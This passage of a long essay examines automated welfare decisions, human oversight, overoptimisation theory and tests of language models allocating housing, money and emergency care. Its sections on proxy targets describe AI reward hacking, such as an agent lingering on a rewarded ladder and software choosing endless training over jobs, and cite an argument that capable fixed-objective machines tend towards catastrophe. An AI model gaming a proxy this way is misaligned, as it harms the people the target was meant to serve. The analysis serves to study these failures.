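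Giving officials extra help doesn't necessarily improve their decisions either. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, ran a randomised trial with Colorado officials who decide unemployment claims. For some of them, a language model suggested questions for the claimant and the employer, which the officials then edited. They liked the tool, and their questions were much better than those in past files. But officials in the trial who worked without it did just as well and just as fast, so something else about the trial, perhaps the attention it got, was probably responsible for the improvement. The tool may have made officials more consistent with one another.

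A reviewer also needs to know which results to doubt. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites work by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. The Dutch officials who checked high-risk childcare claims could not see why a score was high, so they had no specific fact to question. Stewart proposes letting people resubmit a case with one input changed to see whether the result changes. A reviewer could use the same test to check whether a doubtful answer had reduced someone's care by ten hours.

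Whether human review protects people may depend most on what the reviewer knows that the software doesn't. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people given an algorithm's advice predicted better than people without it but worse than the algorithm alone. It also cites a 2025 study in which some judges outperformed an algorithm. Dutch disability assessors likewise rejected unsuitable jobs because of facts their software lacked.

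None of this helps officials who cannot change the result, such as those who cancelled Australian job seekers' payments or who now assess older people for home care. Other officials could change it but don't, such as the staff who did not check the cancellation of Mr D's visa against the tribunal's decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that agencies must be willing to consider that an automated result could be wrong.

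People can also return to old habits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Stevenson in which Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back, a change that a short trial could miss. Most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026).

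### Does oversight excuse bad software?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, made the best-known case against these requirements in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot reliably do the checking the policies expect. Green also argued that the policies make flawed software look acceptable, because an agency can point to the official who makes the final decision, and can blame that official when something goes wrong.

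Australia's aged care minister defended the home-care algorithm in much this way, by pointing to assessors who cannot change its result.

Green wants the agency to show, before it adopts a tool, that using an algorithm is appropriate and that there is evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. The public would then review that case. Michigan would have struggled to make one, because it had no evidence that people who fail to answer a letter have committed fraud.

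Human reviewers do sometimes catch errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova's *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault gave call workers some wrong risk scores. The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Unlike most participants in laboratory studies, they had spoken to the caller and could look at other records.

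Another reply is that the old procedure may also be bad. Magesh and colleagues cite estimates that 20 to 40 percent of decisions in the US Labor Department's workers' compensation system are wrong. If an agency has to justify new software but not the procedure it would replace, claimants may be left with the worse of the two.

Both replies are good reasons to keep people in some decisions, but they don't justify a policy that merely requires a person to be present. An agency could test its reviewers cheaply by slipping cases with known errors into their work and counting how many they catch. It should also include correct cases and count how many the reviewers wrongly change.

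### What a hardship clause adds

A reviewer who looked only for errors would not have helped Esther, the Dutch mother with the missing receipt, because her €18,000 debt was correct under the law as the courts then read it. A hardship clause would have given an official a legal reason to reduce the debt even so, because of the hardship it would cause her.

A hardship clause protects a family only if an official notices the hardship, has time to consider it and is free to act. Suppose a harsh rule puts 1,000 families in serious difficulty. If officials learn about half of them, have time to review half of those cases properly, and are free to make an exception in four fifths of the cases they review, the clause protects 200 families. Doubling the number of officials would not help the 500 families whose difficulties officials never learned about.

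An agency that relies on people to ask for an exception will miss those who don't know they can and those who, like many Australian job seekers, don't disclose their difficulties. It would do better to call people before it takes a large sum from them or stops their only income.

The hardship clause also doesn't address whether Esther's debt is fair. If she could afford €18,000, she might not qualify for relief, but charging her that much over €500 would still be unfair. Proportionate repayment reduces her debt to €450 regardless of her finances. When thousands of people need the same exception, the agency should change the rule and keep the hardship clause for cases that nobody could have listed in advance.

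### Dutch reforms since the scandal

The Dutch parliament added a hardship clause to the general benefits law in 2020, 16 years after the Council of State recommended one. In February 2022 the council's judicial arm strengthened its test of proportionality. Judges may now ask whether a decision was suitable, necessary and fairly balanced, and they review it more closely when more is at stake for the person.

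These changes give parents better arguments on appeal. There is little evidence that they have changed everyday decisions. The second parliamentary inquiry warned in 2024 that old patterns persisted, but it was describing social security as a whole. Counting how many people asked for an exception and how many got one would be a better measure of the clause's effect.

A later reform uses a fixed rule instead. In a case that caused an outcry in 2020, the municipality of Wijdemeren made a woman on social assistance repay about €7,000 because her mother had been buying her groceries. Since January 2026, people on social assistance can receive up to €1,200 a year in gifts without losing benefit. That would not have covered all of the groceries, but it protects people who would not think to ask for an exception, and officials don't have to judge whether to allow gifts within the limit.

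### The law in December 2026

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This applies whether the system uses simple arithmetic or machine learning. But a country may pass a law allowing such decisions, including decisions about benefits, if the law protects people's rights and interests.

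Under European regulators' guidance, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if an official approves every result without looking. The guidance requires review by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's top court also held that a credit score can be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a fraud score that an official nearly always follows.

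The EU AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that providers must enable overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Overseers who are aware of this tendency may still lack the time to resist it. The Act also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

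These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for this kind of system. The Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so it would probably apply to a learned model like the one Toeslagen used, but not to a program that divides a yearly income by 26.

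Australia has no equivalent general law yet. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions, and the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on one in November 2024. A narrower change takes effect on 10 December 2026, when federal agencies and many businesses must state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their computer programs use in decisions that could significantly affect people, and what kinds of decisions those are. A job seeker could learn from such a policy that software is involved in cancelling payments, but not whether an official can stop a cancellation. The proposed framework will do little for people like her unless it requires agencies to give officials that power and check that they use it.

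## What stronger optimisation does to a consideration left out

The six systems applied a fixed method to each case. An agency could instead give software a target, such as completing as many care tasks as the budget allows, and let it search for the allocation that scores highest. If the target leaves out something people need, a more thorough search can leave them worse off. This is called *overoptimisation*, which means optimising a proxy so far that the thing it stood for gets worse.

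Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) gives conditions under which this is bound to happen. In its model, a person values several things, a machine's objective includes only some of them, and all draw on the same limited resources.

### A care budget of 100

Walter, an invented 81-year-old widower, gets help at home from an agency that can spend 100 units a month on him. The money pays for tasks that carers record, such as washing and cooking (m), and for company, which nobody records (u). The care is worth √m + √u to Walter, so each extra unit of either helps him less than the one before. At the start the agency spends 25 on tasks and 49 on company and leaves 26 unspent, which gives a value of 5 + 7 = 12.

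The agency then has software rearrange the budget to complete as many tasks as possible. The software first spends the spare 26 units on tasks, then starts taking from the money budgeted for company.

| Stage | Tasks (m) | Company (u) | Value to Walter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25 | 49 | 12.00 |
| Spare money spent | 51 | 49 | 14.14 |
| About half the company gone | 75 | 25 | 13.66 |
| Nearly all the company gone | 95 | 5 | 11.98 |
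| Tasks only | 100 | 0 | 10.00 |

The software's score rises at every stage. Walter gains while there is spare money and loses after that, but he doesn't fall below his starting point until tasks take up about 95 of the 100 units. An agency that compared his care only with its starting level would see an improvement until then. The steepest loss comes at the end, when moving the last 5 units adds 0.25 to the value of the tasks and takes 2.24 from the value of company.

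### The first theorem

In the general model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L), and the person wants more of each. A state is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where C rises with every attribute. Each attribute i has a minimum value, bᵢ. The machine's objective includes fewer than L of the attributes and rises with each one it includes.

By the first theorem, if optimisation settles at some state s\*, every attribute k that the objective leaves out ends up at its minimum, bₖ (s\*ₖ = bₖ). In Walter's case, C is m + u − 100 and the minimum for company is zero, so company ends at zero.

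The software would end up spending nothing on keeping people company, because as long as any money went to that, moving a little of it to tasks would raise the score.

This argument holds only if every attribute costs money and the software can move that money. If Walter's carer chats to him while she cooks, some of the company is free, and removing it gains nothing unless shorter visits would let her fit in more tasks. Money for company is also safe if the software cannot move it.

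### When the person ends up worse off

An attribute can fall to its minimum without an overall loss. If Walter cared very little about company, spending almost everything on tasks might suit him. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition in a second theorem. For any level of value, the set of states that stay within the resource limit and are worth at least that much must be *compact*. Roughly, this means that anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction eventually runs out of resources or falls below that level. If the condition holds and the minimum of some unmentioned attribute is low enough, optimisation eventually pushes true value below any given level. The condition tends to hold when each increase in an attribute brings less benefit or takes more resources than the last.

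The paper's example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being, but the objective includes only two of these. Whichever two the designers choose, true value eventually drops below its starting level.

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth finds this condition both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it guarantees harm only if the floor is low enough, which it may not be. It is too strong because it excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get. Walter's case is one of these, because the value of his care can't fall below zero, yet he still ends up worse off.

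Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which fits Walter better. It requires that some unmentioned attribute start above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum be worse than the starting state. Walter starts with 49 units of company, and without any company his care is worth at most √100 = 10, which is less than the 12 it is worth at the start.

Whether the software helps or harms Walter therefore depends on what the agency was spending before. If it had been spending only 16 on tasks and 16 on company, his care would have been worth 8, and the same software would have raised it to 10, still well below the 14.14 he would get from an even split. People who already have a good mix of help can lose the most from a narrow target, but those whom the old system neglected may gain even from a bad one. We can use the two conditions to work out where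 optimisation ends up, but not how soon the harm arrives.

### Why the six cases do not test the theorem

None of the six systems compared different ways of distributing money to see which scored best. Robodebt's software divided Daniel's income by 26, and would have produced the same debt however many times it ran. Idaho's statistical software and the Dutch risk model did use a kind of optimisation, but only to fit predictions to past records.

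The agencies did whatever optimising there was, in pursuit of savings. Robodebt's planners, for example, dropped checks that had protected people, and the savings estimate did not count that protection. This is a little like taking money from Walter's company to pay for tasks. But agencies also answer to ministers, courts and newspapers, and they do not pursue a single number as consistently as the model assumes. Nobody measured recipients' welfare as the savings grew, so we can't check whether it followed the curve in Walter's table. The cases illustrate what happens when a decision leaves something out, but they don't test the theorem.

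Better evidence of the curve comes from machine learning. Neth cites work by Gao and colleagues, who found a similar rise and fall when they trained AI systems against a simplified model of the intended reward.

A fixed rule can leave out companionship without harming Walter, as long as nobody reallocates the money. An agency therefore can't assume that a measure that has worked tolerably well in a fixed rule will be safe for software to maximise.

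### Leaving everything else alone

The first remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to let the machine improve the attributes in its objective only if it keeps all the others unchanged. For Walter, company stays at 49, tasks rise to 51, and the software stops there. His care is then worth 14.14, almost exactly the most that 100 units can provide. As long as the other attributes don't change, any gain in the software's score also benefits him.

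As a benefits rule, this might let software add help, but only an official who had spoken to the person could take away help they already had. Brant Fries similarly recommended that Arkansas let existing recipients keep their hours.

A rule that guaranteed Walter's total hours would not protect him, because the software could keep the total the same and replace time spent keeping him company with tasks. The agency would have to guarantee something closer to what he values, such as the length of each visit or how often the same carer comes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to hold a large set of things steady when nobody has listed them.

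The remedy also preserves a bad starting point. If Walter had begun with 1 unit of company, he would end with 99 units of tasks and 1 of company, worth 10.95. Like the freeze on budget cuts in Idaho, it does not help new applicants.

### Changing the target as people respond

The second remedy is to review the results at regular intervals and then keep the objective, replace it or switch the machine off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell choose the next objective using sensitivity, the extra value a person gets from one more unit of resources spent on an attribute. Walter's sensitivity is 1/(2√m) for tasks and 1/(2√u) for company.

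At the start, the marginal gain is 0.100 from spending on tasks and 0.071 from spending on company, so the next unit should go to tasks. Once spending on tasks reaches 51, the gains are 0.0700 and 0.0714, and company is the better use of money. The agency should change the target at about the point where spending on tasks overtakes spending on company.

The proof that this helps depends on two conditions. The machine must not waste resources, since one that destroyed a lot of company for a tiny gain in tasks would be safe only if someone switched it off at once. It must also change things slowly compared with how often people review it. In theory, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome. At each step, the machine trades off only the most and least sensitive attributes and leaves the rest alone.

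A benefits agency could limit how much any reassessment changes a person's care, phone a random sample of recipients a month later, and revise the formula before the next round. Arkansas instead cut Bradley Ledgerwood's care by 24 hours a week in one step, with the next assessment a year away.

Neth objects that an agency able to measure the sensitivity of company would hardly need a proxy. He suggests instead that the agency stop optimising when things start to get worse, and then look for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether people's lives are getting better or worse, but even that can be hard to tell. The effects of a change in care may be delayed, and Walter may be lonelier because a friend has died rather than because his care has changed. Comparing him with people whose care has not changed would help to separate the two causes.

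An agency could also keep some measures out of the software's target and use them to check its results. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes judging an AI system on proxies it did not see in training, and warns that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps in a proxy. A home care agency, for example, might survey recipients about loneliness and watch whether it rises along with the number of completed tasks. If the agency later added the survey to the target, it would need a new independent check.

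### Targets that leave nothing out

Adding company to the target may not solve the problem. Suppose the agency scores each allocation as 2m + u. Company now counts, but a unit of money always earns more points when spent on tasks, so the software spends all 100 units on tasks and Walter's care is again worth 10.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026). An objective that includes every attribute a person cares about, but trades them off at the wrong rates, can lead a machine to the worst of the outcomes where no attribute can be increased without reducing another. In their example, an AI system running a restaurant values both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction, but sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

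The proof shows that such objectives exist, but Cross and colleagues do not address how likely anyone is to choose one. A less crude mistake can do much less damage. If the score were 3√m + √u, the software would spend 90 on tasks and 10 on company, and Walter's care would be worth 12.65, slightly more than at the start. Adding a question to an assessment form therefore helps only if the formula gives the answer a sensible weight.

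A target can also go wrong by rewarding a step towards the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with a model of three states: an ordinary one, a costly means and a valuable goal. Suppose software at an employment service decides what a client does each week. A week of training costs 1, and a week in which a client finds a job is worth 100. After each success, another client is ready for training in 48 weeks on average. A full cycle then averages 50 weeks and is worth 100 − 1 = 99, or 1.98 a week.

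Now suppose the target gives 5 points for each week of training, because training often leads to jobs. Completing the cycle scores (100 + 5)/50 = 2.1 points a week, but keeping one client in training for ever scores 5. The software chooses endless training, which is really worth −1 a week, the worst result possible in this model.

This happens when the means can recur often but the goal can't. The paper's theorems about severe harm cover only the three-state model, but Marklund and colleagues point to a similar result in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. An AI system with rewards learned from human feedback got credit for climbing a ladder on the way to a key. It stayed at the top of the ladder and never finished the level. Software that learns from people's choices is prone to this error, because people often choose things for what they lead to. An employment service could give credit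 only for jobs that last, though it would then wait longer to find out whether its methods work.

### How far to push an imperfect target

Some optimisation of an imperfect target can still be worthwhile, as it was for Walter until the spare money ran out. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove what they call Goldilocks' Law, which states that even with little information about what people want, optimising some proxy by some limited amount improves on the starting point. The law doesn't specify which proxy an agency should use or how far to optimise it.

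The same paper argues that a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective about outcomes tends towards catastrophe, because a safe objective would need an impractical amount of information. The proof assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about the others, or at most reveals how good a group of equally good ones is. This is a strong assumption, because people can usually generalise from one case to another. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether continually updating the objective would avoid the problem.

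The model behind Walter's example also assumes that the machine fully achieves its objective. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) points out that trained models never satisfy their objectives perfectly. The software might therefore stop before it removes all of Walter's company, but an agency can't count on the error favouring him.

The damage from hard optimisation can also depend on how large the errors in a measure get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that if extreme gaps between the measure and the goal are common enough, optimising the measure too far harms the goal. Otherwise, optimising it further may just be useless. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this analysis to cases where the size of the gap is related to the goal.

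Suppose Idaho had used its spending records to find the ten people with the greatest needs. If every record were wrong by a few hundred dollars, the ten highest spenders would still mostly be people who needed a lot of care. But one record gave a person a budget of $24 million. With enough errors of that size, most of the top ten would be there because of typing mistakes, and a search for the single neediest person would almost certainly pick someone whose record was wrong.

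## Which failures carry over to language models that allocate help

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read a letter, which none of the six systems could do. This is the best reason to hope it would treat people better. Nomsa, the South African applicant, could explain that the R700 was her grandmother's, and a model could check that the money left her account the same afternoon. Teresa could mention the neighbour she pays to drive her to dialysis, even though no question covers it. A model could flag an assessment that recorded a double amputee as having no mobility problem. Claimants could answer its questions at midnight, in their own language. It could also search every file in the country for signs of hardship, including the files of people who never complain, which no government could hire enough officials to do.

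But finding a fact doesn't help anyone if the law forbids officials to use it. Whoever decides must also give the fact similar weight in similar cases, and someone must be able to correct the result. In the example of the harsh rule, 1,000 families were in serious difficulty and officials helped only 200. If a model found 900 of these families instead of 500, officials would still have time to review only 250 and would still help about 200, though they could start with the worst cases. If the law allowed no exceptions, they couldn't help any of the families.

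### Ranking homeless households in St Louis

In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) tested language models on real records from homeless services in St Louis. They had questionnaires from 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people, collected between 2021 and 2024. Each form has 35 to 54 questions on matters such as where people sleep, their health and any time in jail. The city turns the answers into a vulnerability score, which helps determine who gets scarce housing first.

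Because the records are confidential, the researchers used two small models that they could run on their own computers, Meta's Llama-3-8B and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each pair of households, a model had to assign transitional housing, which is long-term and scarce, to one and a place in an emergency shelter to the other. The prompt did not specify which kind of household should come first. The researchers gave each model about 40 percent of all possible pairs, combined the choices into a ranking, and repeated the process.

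The table shows how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

| Comparison | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's first and second runs | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek's first and second runs | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Llama's two runs and the city's score | −0.18, −0.19 | −0.07, −0.20 | −0.15, −0.16 |
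| DeepSeek's two runs and the city's score | 0.12, 0.07 | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.06, 0.04 |

A family could be near the front of the queue in one run and near the back in the next, although nothing about the family had changed. Llama's rankings correlated slightly negatively with the city's score, while DeepSeek's correlated slightly positively. Living in a car moved a family up in one of Llama's first two rankings and down in the other. Unanswered questions also affected the order.

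The researchers then tested how well each ranking predicted which households had received intensive housing help, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For single adults, the city's score reached 0.69, Llama about 0.62 and DeepSeek about 0.52. For families and young people, no ranking did better than 0.57. This is a weak test, because who gets housed depends heavily on what is available at the time. The city's score is also a doubtful standard, because White clients tended to score higher than others in Los Angeles, which uses the same questionnaire.

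In a separate experiment, Pokharel and colleagues gave eight larger models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, ten pairs of households from an earlier study. The models mostly made the same choices when asked again. When they saw only a prediction of each household's risk of becoming homeless again, GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly always chose the household at higher risk, while the other seven tended to choose the one at lower risk. Two cities that bought different models could therefore end up with opposite housing policies without having debated them.

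Much of the instability in the rankings disappeared in a follow-up, *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), which used the same St Louis records and the same Llama model, along with two other small models. The new prompt defined vulnerability as the likelihood of needing homeless services again within two years, and asked for a brief reason. Correlations between runs were between 0.85 and 0.93, on a measure that usually gives lower figures than the one used in the first study. The rankings still contained contradictions. In roughly 2 to 5 of every 100 groups of three households, a model put A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A.

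Llama-3-8B dates from 2024, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable. But Llama's rankings became stable without any increase in its capability. The researchers changed other details besides the definition, so the definition may not explain all of the improvement. Even so, the first study is better evidence about vague instructions than about the limits of language models.

The follow-up did not test whether the stable rankings were right. Pokharel and colleagues note that their measures cannot detect perfectly consistent bias in a model.

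### How newer models weigh people's claims

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models on emergency medicine in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*. They used 576 written cases, 64 of which doctors had classed as emergencies. They asked each model how likely the patient was to need emergency care and, separately, what it recommended.

GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 identified between 94 and 100 percent of the emergencies and wrongly sent 12 to 28 percent of the other patients to hospital. An earlier study had found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, caught only 48 percent of emergencies, with about 10 percent false alarms. But GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly ran the service, was also good at ranking cases by urgency. Yamin and colleagues attribute much of the gap to how heavily the service weighed a missed emergency against a needless hospital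 visit. When they told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless visit, it caught about 50 percent more emergencies without an increase in false alarms.

A benefits agency has to make the same choice. If wrongly refusing someone is *k* times as bad as wrongly paying them, the agency should pay whenever the chance that the person qualifies exceeds

1/(1 + *k*).

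Suppose a model estimates that a claimant has a 30 percent chance of qualifying for a benefit. If wrongly refusing her is five times as bad as wrongly paying her, the threshold for payment is about 17 percent and she gets the benefit. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent and she doesn't.

If an agency doesn't choose *k*, the model's default applies. In the medical cases, that default varied between models and with how much reasoning the researchers had them do. Stating a ratio usually helped, though Claude models shifted less than the instructions required.

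Models can also weigh factors that should not count. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, divide $10,000 among people asking for help with rent, medical bills or education. In one set of appeals, every writer faces eviction, but for different reasons. One lost a job after months of weak sales, another quit to look for something better, and a third was fired for missing shifts because of drinking.

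On average, people whose need had an outside cause received $469 more than those whose need came from a voluntary choice, who received $691 more than those with a stigmatised cause such as alcoholism. People with a stigmatised cause received $795 more if they were getting treatment or had otherwise begun to put things right. Surveys find that the public judges welfare claimants in much the same way, and the models that followed this pattern most closely were large. Under a rent benefit that depends only on income and rent, all of these people should receive the same amount.

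The claimant's apparent race or gender mattered much less, but the effect was larger when the test was less obvious. When requests differed only in the name, most models split the money equally almost every time. When the requests also described different situations, the average gap between White and other claimants rose from $36 to $121. An agency that checks for bias by changing only the name on a claim could therefore miss most of that bias.

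Equal shares can be unfair too. In a home-care programme, they would be hardest on the most disabled people. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found that when 11 models chose justice as the deciding value in health-care dilemmas, they mostly treated it as equal distribution and less often as giving more to those in greater need.

### What governments use now

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays benefits and pensions to around 23 million people. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the department was testing an AI model to select claims for staff to review under Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. DWP says staff will make all the decisions. A tool that selects claims doesn't have to be a language model.

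The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that these reviews check whether someone is getting too much, too little or the right amount. This purpose may explain how the test is consistent with the ministerial answer of 22 October in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". The minister did not say how many claims AI models had referred, how many referrals were upheld or how the rates differed between groups, although an MP had asked for all three.

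DWP used a machine-learning model to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances. In July 2025 it was the department's only such model in live use at scale, according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2025). The Public Law Project, a legal charity, reports in *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* that the model discriminated against older people, disabled people and people of certain nationalities. A model that only selects cases, like this one and the Dutch risk model, can still put some groups through more checks than others.

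In other uses, AI has a less direct role in decisions. The National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation*, published in October 2026, mentions AI that helps keep child maintenance payments going and produce staff training materials. In the Colorado trial, the language model only provided advice to the officials who decided unemployment claims.

Los Angeles has considered AI for matching homeless people to housing. In 2024, Los Angeles County had about 75,000 homeless people, and most of the 22,266 permanent housing units in the area's system were already occupied. For *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*, Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 policymakers there, who were open to such a tool if it was carefully designed and worked alongside human decision-makers. The tool they saw, which is not a language model, estimates which type of help would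 get each person out of homelessness and assigns people to queues.

The researchers showed them one version in which racial groups received permanent housing at equal rates and another in which the groups left homelessness at equal rates. A single policy is very unlikely to achieve both, so somebody has to choose between them, however capable the software is.

### Which of the old faults would remain

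For each recurring fault, the table gives a judgement and its basis. None of the evidence comes from a language model that decides real benefit claims.

| Fault | Effect of a more capable model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The agency never collects a relevant fact | Less common, if the model can ask questions | Inference; mixed evidence from casework |
| A fact carries no weight, or a poor proxy replaces it | Less common, if officials set clear priorities | Experiments outside benefits |
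| The law excludes the fact | No change | Inference |
| The person who knows cannot act | No change | Inference |
| The software departs from the law | Could improve or worsen | Inference; one experiment on legal rules |
| Savings targets reward errors | Worse | Inference |
| Claimants must correct the agency's errors | Could improve or worsen | Inference |
| One error affects many people | Worse | Inference; models shared a bias in one experiment |

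A model can ask for missing facts, but it must then recognise which ones matter. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) describes a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency in which models could trace themes through a case but could not correctly identify which notes related to a family's goals, especially in complicated cases. Newer models may do better, but they still can't use information that nobody has disclosed. In Australia, for example, officials often learned only late in the process why a job seeker could not manage the tasks.

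If an agency tells a model to divide yearly income by 26, even a better model will do it. It might add a warning that Daniel seems to have earned all the money before he claimed benefits, but the warning protects him only if somebody reads it and can stop the debt.

Esther would still have owed €18,000 under the law as the Dutch courts read it in those years. If a model had quietly cut her debt to €450, the result would have been kinder but contrary to the courts' rulings. If it had done this only for parents with sympathetic stories, it would also have been unfair to the others. Even if a model reached the same conclusion as Valerie's assessor, that she needed level 4, it could not give her that level while the law bars anyone from changing the result.

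A language model could be very useful for checking whether software follows the law. In the job seekers' case, it could have compared the amended Act with the program and drafted the test that nobody wrote. Officials could then have checked its finding before anyone lost money.

Letting a model decide claims directly from legislation is riskier. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compares the answers of eight models, including some from the Claude and GPT-5 families, with those of a formal rules program. The models fell short on chains of exceptions, in which a rule has an exemption and the exemption has its own exceptions. Benefits law has many such chains. Having a model help write ordinary code that people can test would be safer.

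Savings targets could do more harm when a language model reads the files. Before Robodebt, Australian officers had time to review only the most suspicious files, which spared many people with small discrepancies. A model could read all the files, so an agency under pressure to save money could pursue much weaker cases. The DWP has promised gross savings of £14.6 billion by the end of 2030–31 from its work on fraud, error and debt, which includes extending Universal Credit reviews. A review that finds an underpayment helps the claimant but presumably adds nothing to those savings.

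Claimants could use language models too. A chatbot could explain an Arkansas assessment or help Nomsa write an appeal, though it could not help her much if the tribunal refused to look at new evidence. An agency could also use the availability of these tools to justify leaving even more of the work to claimants.

### Risks the old systems did not have

Robodebt's error was confined to one scheme. If a language model judged unemployment claims, housing applications and disability benefits for several agencies, it could make the same mistake about a person at each one. Checking its decisions with another company's model might not help, because the effect of blame in Lukk's experiment was consistent across models from seven companies.

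Companies also update their models, sometimes without changing the name. Two people who file identical claims a month apart could then get different results, and a reviewer might be unable to rerun the version used to refuse the first claim. An agency would need to keep the exact model and instructions used for each decision for as long as people can appeal it.

A model can also give convincing reasons for a wrong refusal. Robodebt's notices stated a sum without explaining it, which gave people a reason to be suspicious. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), researchers gave models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. GPT-4.1 extracted details such as dates and parties with more than 97 percent accuracy, but the legal reasoning in the models' written rulings was on average less than 40 percent accurate. A claimant who sees that a ruling has the names and dates right may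 conclude that the rest is right too.

The models of late 2026 are much more capable than GPT-4.1 and would probably make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes might be harder to spot. Some of the small models in the second St Louis study chose one household and then gave reasons for choosing the other, a contradiction that any reader could catch. A stronger model is more likely to give reasons that fit its decision, even when the decision is wrong.

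Modest wording is also a poor guide to whether a model decides consistently. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) compares how experts and language models judged whether people should get disability benefits. The models scored much higher than the experts on a questionnaire about intellectual humility, but higher scores did not go with more consistent decisions in either group.

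Claimants who write better may also get more. Lukk's experiment doesn't measure this directly, because it varied the cause of people's need and not the quality of their writing, but it does show that one paragraph can shift hundreds of dollars between people facing the same eviction. A good adviser will teach a claimant to mention the weak sales and leave out the drinking. Claimants who are ashamed, ill or writing in a second language may leave out the fact that would have helped them most.

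Human officials have the same weakness, as the job seekers' cases showed. An agency could reduce it by having the model extract a fixed set of facts from each account, asking the claimant to confirm them, and deciding the claim from those facts alone. But then any fact outside the set would again have no effect on the decision.
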